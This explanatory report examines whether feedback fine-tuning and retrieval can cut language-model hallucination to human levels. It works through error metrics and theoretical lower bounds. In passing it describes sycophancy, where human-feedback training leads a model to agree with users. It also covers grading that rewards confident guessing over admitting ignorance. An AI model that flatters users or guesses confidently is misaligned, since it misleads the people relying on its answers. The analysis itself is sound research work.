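# Can human feedback and retrieval bring language-model error down to human levels?

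## The claim, the two corrective layers and how error is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a step called pretraining, and then add corrective layers to make its answers more useful and more often true. The two main ones are feedback fine-tuning, which trains the model further on judgements of its answers, and retrieval, which fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

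Corrected models still hallucinate, meaning they present plausible false statements as fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered a term from statistics, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

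Some critics think that corrective layers only bring a model closer to what its training data already cover, so its error on rare or novel questions stays above that of a reliable person. This view is the ceiling claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the core argument in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, where he writes that current machine learning is bad at outliers and fails once a case lies far enough from its training examples. Marcus wrote in February 2024 that retrieval might reduce hallucinations somewhat but "certainly won't come close to eliminating them". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he dates the underlying argument to 1998, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he still held that language models were not reliable.

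Kalai and three colleagues blame incentives for hallucinations. Three of the four did the work at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining pushes models towards plausible falsehoods, and that the usual tests sustain the problem because counting only right answers rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of an earlier version of the work, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

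Marcus and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to. Marcus mostly objects that models answer unfamiliar questions incorrectly, and OpenAI's remedy is for the model not to answer them. A model that abstains on every unfamiliar question never hallucinates on one, but it doesn't help anyone who asks one. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

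The ceiling claim is easier to test in pieces. It amounts to three statements:

1. Error is higher where training data are thin.
2. Corrective layers do not remove that gap.
3. The error that remains exceeds human error on the same questions.

All three have to hold. The claim fails if retrieval brings error on obscure facts down to the level of famous ones, however bad the model was without retrieval. It also fails if the gap remains but people do even worse on the same questions. Which people to test, and what tools and how much time to give them, is a separate problem. Showing that corrected models make mistakes is therefore not enough. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, reports that retrieval has begun to raise accuracy, "but not 100%". That is undisputed, but it doesn't establish the claim, because people do not reach 100% either.

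The word "cannot" makes this a claim about future systems as well as current ones. An audit that finds many errors in a product shows how that product did on those questions at that time, which is some evidence about the next product but not proof. One system that matched reliable people across a fair sample of rare and novel questions would refute the claim.

### Pretraining

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In pretraining, which produces the base model, the developer runs the model over the corpus and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This training minimises the average of −log(p),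 where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a token at p = 0.5 and 4.6 for a token at p = 0.01, so it is large when the model gives a very low probability to a token that appears in the text.

This procedure doesn't mark statements as true or false. As OpenAI points out, the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and learns to approximate their overall distribution. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". If the corpus repeats a birthday many times, as it does Einstein's, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the right date. If the birthday is missing, the model still assigns probability to a date, but spreads it over many that fit the sentence. Generation then draws one of them, and the reader gets a specific date in the same confident form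 as Einstein's.

### Feedback fine-tuning

The best-known form of feedback fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer usually starts with a base model already trained on example dialogues and has it produce two or more answers to the same prompt. People then mark the answer they prefer.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so the developer uses them to fit a stand-in. This is the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, r. The standard fitting rule treats the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as

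1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

People would split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and would choose an answer with a two-point lead about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible.

The last step is to optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to be maximised is, on average,

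r − β · log(π / π₀),

where π is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without some such restraint the model tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded their journal article, lists RLHF among the methods that reduce hallucinations, along with reinforcement learning from AI feedback and direct preference optimisation. In the first of these alternatives, another model makes the comparisons. The second trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The gains the preprint mentions include fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These are favourable cases for feedback because the corpus usually contains the correct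 account many times, alongside the myth, so feedback only has to make the model favour the correct account.

If the corpus never mentions a birthday, however, the model can produce the right date only by luck, and this kind of training reinforces answers that the model itself produces. This makes the ceiling claim plausible for feedback. But the model can also answer "I don't know", and feedback can make that answer more likely if the judge rewards it.

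Human judges reward the answers they prefer, which are not always true. In a hypothetical case, a user asks when a village bridge was built, and the model's two sampled answers are "1874" and "I'm not sure". A judge without a record to check may well pick the date, and the reward model then learns to score confident dates above admissions of ignorance. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes a related side effect called sycophancy, in which fine-tuning on human feedback makes a model inclined to agree with its users and avoid contradicting them.

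Automatic checking replaces the judge's taste with a test. The checker may run a program against unit tests, compare a final number with an answer key, or pass a formal proof to software that verifies every step. The answer gets a reward only if it passes. Confident prose earns no credit, which is why this method suits mathematics and programming so well. But most questions that people ask a chatbot have no test or answer key. And a checker that gives zero both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know" makes guessing the better policy, since a guess sometimes passes. Kalai and colleagues object to this incentive, which does not depend on human taste.

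### Retrieval

Retrieval changes the model's input without changing its weights. Marcus's essay gives the example of a model whose training data name X as a state's senator, but Y has since won the seat. Retraining the model to update one fact would be far too expensive, so the developer connects it to an up-to-date source.

When a user asks who the senator is, the system first turns the question into a search query, sometimes using the user's own words and often having the model write it. A search engine then ranks the passages in a collection, or on the web, against that query. It may match words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes for each text so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system inserts the top few passages into the prompt, before or after the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model then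 generates its answer token by token as before, but the text it is continuing now includes a report of the election.

Each step can fail. The query may be poor, and this risk is greatest on subjects the model knows least about. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model has to understand context and acronyms to search efficiently. The search may miss the right page or return one about someone else with the same name. The page may be inaccurate. The model may also have the right passage in its prompt and still write something the passage does not support. Marcus collected several such cases from readers in early 2024. In one, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described a user's views accurately but attached links about other people with the same first name and a link to a playlist that did not exist.

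Marcus considered that last kind of failure the fundamental one. Citing the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he argued that dependable retrieval would require a tool that compares a model's output with a source text and determines, with very high accuracy, whether the two agree. In 2024 he saw no reason to think such a tool existed. His argument is still compatible with a large improvement on rare facts. A fact that occurs once in the training corpus may have its own page in the retrieval collection, and reading a date off a page is much easier than recalling it. Researchers call a test closed-book when the model has no documents to read and answers from its weights alone.

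### Measures of error

Graders usually sort answers to factual questions into three categories, which are right, wrong, and abstentions, where the model says instead that it does not know or needs more information. Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis add a fourth for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. One of their questions asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so they grade "25" as partially correct.

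Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. Their test, a closed-book set of 6,000 questions, then uses three measures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining or giving a partial answer. The net score, called the Omniscience Index in the 2025 paper, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

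An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Two models each answer the same 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Unanswered | 8 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 12% | 2% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 13% | 3.8% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 4% |
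| Net score | 68 | 48 |

Model A failed to get 20 questions right and gave wrong answers to 12 of them, or 60%. Model B failed to get 50 right and gave wrong answers to two of them, or 4%. Model B made fewer errors if only false statements count, but Model A made fewer if every question that leaves the user without a right answer counts.

Model A has a hallucination rate of 60%, but only 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. The rate leaves out right answers, so a model with 98 right answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would give Model A 12% instead of the 60% it gets under Jackson and colleagues' definition. This report uses Jackson and colleagues' definition unless otherwise noted.

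The net score also assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Kalai and colleagues make that assumption adjustable by scoring a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q)L, which is better than the zero for abstaining only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). At L = 0, which is plain accuracy, the model should always guess. At L = 1, the net score, it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, at L = 3 more than 75%, and at L = 9 more than 90%.

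In the example, Model A scores 80 − 12L and Model B scores 50 − 2L. They tie at 44 points when L = 3. Model A leads when L is lower, but at L = 9 it scores −28 while Model B scores 32. As the table shows, Model A gave 40 more answers than Model B, with 30 more right and 10 more wrong, a yield of 75%. The extra right answers justify the extra errors in a pub quiz, but come nowhere near justifying them for drug doses.

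Real models differ in the same way. OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but per hundred questions it gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones than the newer model.

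A model can do well on any single figure with an uninteresting strategy. One that abstains on everything has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues admit that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. The amount of abstention also depends on the instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and the same model would probably guess more without that instruction. On the current edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model does not have the lowest hallucination rate. The company's general index of model ability now counts the two separately, and Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists their weights in the total as 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate.

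Calibration, the remaining measure, is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong half the time, if it reports 50% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right. Calibration helps a model abstain well because the rule above works only if q is close to the model's actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time but reports 95% confidence will answer at L = 9, where it should abstain.

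### Rare facts and novel problems

The ceiling claim covers "rare or novel questions", but the two kinds place different demands on a model. A rare fact seldom appears in the training data, perhaps only once. An obscure person's date of birth, for example, cannot be deduced from other facts, so the model must either have stored it or find a document that contains it. Otherwise it should abstain.

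A novel problem is one whose answer or method of solution is not in the training data. There may be no written answer to look up, but the answer may follow from what the model has learned. Long reasoning can help, and so can making many attempts and using a checker to discard the bad ones.

Some spectacular recent cases come from mathematics. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported on 20 November 2026 that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann Hypothesis. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models. The original hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. The proof, which was not in any training corpus, runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every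 step. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the models for months.

That guidance matters for judging what a model can do alone, but the checker matters more for error rates. Lean accepts a correct proof no matter how many failed attempts came before it. A verified proof therefore shows that a model and its user could reach an answer far outside the training data, but not how often the same model is wrong when nothing checks it. Marcus (2026) raised this problem in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, about an earlier batch of AI proofs that October. He noted that OpenAI's initial report gave no failure rate, and he could not tell whether the method would work at all outside fields where software can verify the answer. A birthday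 is outside those fields, because a program cannot check it without a record of the date.

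## Proofs that a model trained on text must make some errors

Several groups of theorists have tried to prove that a model trained on text must make some errors. Some of their theorems set a minimum error rate. Others show only that errors never disappear completely, which would be true even of a model that erred once in a billion answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Almost every language model gives some probability to every possible string, including false ones, so it can hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often it must. Their answer covers arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to the rest of the corpus, such as their example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523. A model can get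 that right without having seen it, by learning how numbers are ordered.

The two theorists assume conditions that favor the model. The corpus consists of n documents drawn independently from one unchanging source. None contains a falsehood, and each states at most one fact. The model generates text without a prompt, so trick questions can't mislead it. Real conditions are mostly less favorable, although they concede that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum error rate.

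The proof depends on how much the corpus leaves out. Statisticians call the chance that the fact in one more document from the same source would be new to the corpus the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, building on an idea of Alan Turing's: the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. This works because we can take any document out of the corpus and treat it as the new one. Its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when it appeared once in the whole corpus.

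The proof also uses calibration, which here describes the text a model produces, not its confidence in an answer. A model is calibrated if, when we group all statements by the probability it gives each one, every group as a whole is as common in the model's output as in the source.

The rest of the argument is short. If a fifth of the facts in new documents are missing from the corpus, a calibrated model puts about a fifth of its probability on statements outside the corpus. Nothing in the corpus separates the true statements in that set from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that fifth therefore goes to falsehoods. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

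hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a falsehood. The once-seen share is Good and Turing's estimate. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's groups of statements depart from their shares in the source. The next term is small when a kind of fact has vastly more false versions than true ones, as facts about lunches do. The last term allows for error in the estimate and is tiny for a large corpus. The formula also requires regularity, which means roughly that all statements missing from the corpus are equally likely to be true. In a looser version, their chances of being true can differ by a limited factor.

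### A worked example with birthdays

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The other 80 million repeat the birthdays of better-known people. Because 20% of the statements appear only once, about one in five new birthday statements from the same source would be about someone whose birthday is not in the corpus. A calibrated model states birthdays missing from the corpus about a fifth of the time. It has no information about these dates and is right about once in 365 attempts, so its hallucination rate is just under 20%.

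The model makes these errors about people who are missing from the corpus. The birthdays that appear once serve only to estimate how much is missing, and a model that memorised them all would face the same minimum error rate. In the 20% figure, people are also weighted by how often the source mentions them, so Einstein counts many times. The error rate would probably be higher on a list of people picked at random.

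The 2023 formula is actually too loose to prove this for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and subtracting it from 0.20 leaves nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repaired this in their 2025 preprint, with a version that also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" in the corpus. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which chance picked from a fixed set of options independently of every other answer. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is then at least

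once-seen share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and δ is again a measure of miscalibration. For the invented corpus this comes to 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, less δ. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error stays within a fraction of a point of 20% on such data, so no better proof could raise the minimum much.

This bound does yield a number, and it supports the first part of the ceiling claim, that error is higher where training data are sparse. The number applies to one kind of fact at a time, and computing it requires counting how often each fact appears in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches are unique, which would put the error rate for such statements near one half.

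Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that a model cannot escape the bound through miscalibration alone. They keep the assumptions that true statements are scarce and that unseen ones are equally likely to be true. Any model that gives probability to statements outside its corpus then almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. They also bound the rate. If there are a million unseen statements for every fact, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. A miscalibrated model can hallucinate at a rate below the once-seen share, but only by producing new statements less often, for example by abstaining.

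Das and Srivastava also tested the idea on very simple models, which choose each word based on the few words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether the output could pass as a review. The share of output that failed closely tracked the share that was not in the training data. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the models were tiny and the judges assessed whether a text resembled a review, not whether it was true.

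These results apply only to rare facts because of their assumption about unseen statements. A correct proof of a new theorem is also missing from the corpus, but a model may be able to tell it from an incorrect proof by checking the steps. The bound therefore gives no minimum error for novel problems.

### Generating text and judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derive their version from a more general result that also covers errors unrelated to missing facts. They reason that a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones to write only valid ones, so a model that is bad at telling them apart will also generate errors.

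To make this precise, they set up a classification test. Half of its items are valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training source. The other half are errors picked evenly from the set of all plausible errors. Any base model can take the test by means of a simple rule, which is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The result is

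err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

On the left, err is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, err_iiv is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model produces a statement above the threshold and the probability that the source does.

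To prove the bound, suppose the rule wrongly accepts a share s of all the errors and wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share t of the source. Each wrongly accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least s of the model's output. Strings the rule rejects make up at least t − δ of the output. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors. The model's total error is therefore at least s + t − |V|/|E| − δ. Since each half of the test counts equally, s + t is exactly twice the misclassification rate.

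In the birthday example, suppose a model reproduces every birthday in the corpus and guesses evenly among 365 dates for everyone else. Each guess has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects all of them, including the true ones. These true guesses make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling that gives an error rate of 20% again, minus about half a percentage point for the small terms.

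Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower the training penalty. Because δ is the rate at which the penalty changes as this scaling begins, training that can make the adjustment drives δ towards zero. Feedback fine-tuning optimises a different objective and can increase δ, which is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models.

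The same reasoning covers models that are a poor fit for a task. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" based only on the words "out of". It must be wrong at least half the time, although the corpus is full of correct examples. A better model eliminates this error. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and found the one D.

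The inequality assumes an error-free corpus and the same mix of questions as in training. It gives a number only if the misclassification rate has a known minimum. Such a minimum is known for random birthdays and for trigram models, but not for a modern model facing novel problems.

### Limited memory

The once-seen bound does not explain why models have often invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination. A published article usually appears in many places, so few article titles should be once-seen. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store everything they read. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out the effects of such a shortage.

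They rule out missing facts by assuming a closed world, in which the training data contain every fact and any other statement counts as false. The facts are random, like phone numbers, and make up a very small share of plausible statements. For each statement, the model outputs a confidence x, between 0 and 1, that it is a fact. The penalty is −ln(x) if the statement is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is not, so confident mistakes receive very large penalties.

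Guo and Li proved that a model without enough memory does best by giving every fact the same high confidence and most non-facts zero. It gives the remaining non-facts, a share q of them, exactly the confidence it gives to facts. Forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of everything would be a worse use of the memory. Similarly, a doorkeeper with room to note only the guests' initials would admit every guest, but also any stranger whose initials match.

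The theorem behind this is a rate-distortion theorem, which relates the amount of storage to the errors that remain. The minimum memory per fact, in bits, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's confidence scores on facts and its scores on non-facts. This quantity measures how different the two sets of scores are. For the optimal model it simplifies to

bits per fact = log₂(1/q),

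so each extra bit halves q. With ten bits per fact, q is 1/1,024. That sounds small, but false statements are so numerous that many get through. If there were 10,000 real 13-digit identity numbers among the ten trillion possible ones, about ten billion false numbers would look as certain to the model as the real ones.

A confidence threshold does not help this model, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts those non-facts. Guo and Li prove a similar result for every rule that gives a yes-or-no answer. When memory is fixed, a rule that accepts fewer falsehoods also rejects more facts.

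Guo and Li checked the theory by training small networks from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. As the theory predicts, some strings outside the list received the same high confidence as strings on it. The networks used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the error they achieved. When Guo and Li penalised mistakes on listed strings more heavily, the networks recognised more of them but also accepted many more strings outside the list. When the penalty was low, the results matched the theory less well, because the scores for listed and unlisted strings spread out instead of concentrating at one or two points.

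In a second experiment, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 items. The items were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. For the ISBNs, they built false numbers with realistic publisher prefixes. Over twelve runs, the model used 14 to 22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and error.

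These experiments support the theorem for models that judge whether a string is on a list. They did not test how often a model makes false statements when it answers questions in its own words. The theorem gives an exact number once the memory per fact is known, but nobody knows how many bits a commercial chatbot uses to store a fact such as a birthday. A product that can look facts up also need not be limited by this memory, because it does not have to store them in its weights.

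### The computability argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a proof that uses no statistics. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and gives an output. They represent the truth as another function, f, which assigns one correct answer to every input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however long it trains, its answer differs from f's on at least one input.

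The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write the models in a list and number the possible questions. Then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. A small invented case shows the pattern:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
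|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong on the question with its own number. The list of models can be infinite and can include every model at every stage of training, as long as a program could generate the list. Xu and colleagues point out that such a list exists for all programs that run in polynomial time, which include every current language model. They then strengthen the construction by making the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of models 1 through i. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, so each model fails on infinitely many inputs.

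The argument holds regardless of the training data or the model's design, but it shows only that the error rate is above zero. It also defines the correct answers in terms of the models' own answers, without connecting them to medicine, history or anything else that people ask about. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they name real tasks that exceed a model's computing time, such as listing every string of length n over two letters, which takes about 2ⁿ steps. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach, which clearly include giving someone's birthday.

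The proof applies equally to language models, calculators, databases, and any person whose answers a computer could in principle simulate. It therefore cannot support the part of the ceiling claim that compares models with people.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the halting problem, which was not designed to make models fail. The problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong on only finitely many programs. Someone could then store the correct answers for those programs in a table and use the model for all the others. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong on infinitely many programs. People do ask whether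 code will terminate, so this example is closer to ordinary use than a diagonal construction. But the proof does not show how many of the programs that people actually ask about are among those the model gets wrong.

The same paper adds an argument based on model size. A model that takes c bits to describe is one of at most about 2ᶜ possible models, while the number of possible truth functions grows without limit as inputs get longer. Some truth functions are therefore too complex for the model to reproduce. This argument again assumes very little and gives no error rate. The paper also restates the theorem about infinitely many failures, but its proof contains an error. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it contradicts each model on only one question. The construction by Xu and colleagues does prove the theorem.

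### How often users would meet the failures

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely fail in use. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. If the model is wrong on every question after the twentieth, each question a user asks has about a one-in-a-million chance of being one of those.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove a slightly stronger form of the computability result. They also prove that, for any truth function and any fixed distribution of inputs, some training method brings the probability of an unacceptable answer as close to zero as desired, given enough good data. The same model can satisfy both theorems. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data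 or the algorithm, and that diagonal arguments cannot explain it.

Suzuki and colleagues also make strong assumptions. Every answer in the training data must be acceptable, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. The method in their proof memorises the training data. It stores every question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else, so it works only once the corpus covers nearly everything that anyone will ask. The amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters, far more than any corpus could hold. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is huge and that their framework cannot avoid it, because they assume nothing about the structure of language or truth.

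This shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent, but it doesn't show that any real model can reach a negligible error rate. It is also compatible with the once-seen bound. If a corpus is so complete that hardly any question is new, the once-seen share is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate that follows from it. Kalai and Vempala give a reason to doubt that real text will be that complete soon. In many natural collections, a steady fraction of the items appears only once even as the collection grows.

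Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, found the same separation between the number of errors and their rate in a more abstract setting. An algorithm receives strings from an unknown formal language, one at a time, and after each must produce a new string from that language. It is given only the collection of languages to which the unknown one belongs. For some collections, every algorithm can be forced into infinitely many errors, yet one algorithm keeps its long-run error rate at zero. For every rate above zero, up to and including 100%, there is also a collection on which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can guarantee. The lowest achievable error rate therefore depends on the collection and cannot be inferred from the fact that errors never end.

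## What abstention, feedback and lookup change in theory

The statistical lower bounds on error apply to models whose output matches the statistics of their training text. A system that does not have to match those statistics can avoid hallucination completely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues described one in their 2025 preprint for OpenAI that combines a table of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" from the table, works out 3 + 8 with the calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the table has no mistakes, the system never states a falsehood.

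A system built from a table of answers and a calculator can't do most of what people use a chatbot for. It can't look up a question missing from the table, and it may fail on one that is there if the user words it differently. But the calculator can handle sums that nobody has written down, so a system can solve new problems without error when a fixed procedure gives the answer.

In the earlier birthday example, a fifth of new statements concerned people whose birthdays were missing from the corpus, and a calibrated model had an error rate of just under 20%. A model that gives the birthdays it has stored and says "I don't know" about everyone else would have an error rate of zero. This is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, δ. The model puts all its probability on responses above the theorem's threshold, while the source, which always gives a date, puts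 only about 80% there. That makes δ about 20%, so the bound falls to about zero. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out the extreme case in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai: a model that says "I don't know" to everything has a δ close to 1.

In a talk on the OpenAI paper, co-author Santosh Vempala said that training after pretraining could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The birthday model reaches zero by declining to answer a fifth of the questions.

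A similar trade-off appears in the theory of formal languages, where a language is a set of strings. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a program can often learn to produce new valid strings without learning exactly which strings are valid. It only has to stay within some infinite part of the language, but then it may never produce the rest. The OpenAI preprint cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

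### When an answer is worth the risk

A model that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. Kalai and colleagues propose writing their scoring rule into the question, as a confidence threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer, L in the earlier version, becomes t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" 0. With a probability q of being right, the expected score from answering is

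q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so the test-taker can read the break-even confidence directly from the question.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is an error.) A model with 80% confidence in each of ten answers would, on average, get eight right and two wrong, scoring 8 − 6 = 2 points. At 70% confidence, it would average seven right and three wrong, scoring 7 − 9 = −2, so leaving all ten blank would be better. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

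An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, answering with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8, compared with 0.75 for abstaining, so the model should still answer. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it easier to understand.

The right threshold depends on how harmful an error would be, which can vary even for the same question. In Horokh and Rizzo's example, a wrong birthday may not matter in casual use but could be harmful in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment.

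If the question does not state the confidence threshold t, the best policy depends on a penalty that the model has to guess. If it does, the best policy at every threshold is to answer whenever confidence exceeds t, which the preprint calls behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by raising t and seeing whether the model's errors fall as they should. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, tell candidates the penalty in advance. Chatbot users rarely state a penalty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

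### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Under ordinary accuracy, t is zero, so guessing always beats abstaining. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will rank above a model that abstains on all of them.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, other models grade answers on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that does not help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

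Search does not change this incentive. According to the preprint, the argument covers every language model, including those with retrieval. A search may raise q from almost nothing to 95%, but when it finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Search may also fail to help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

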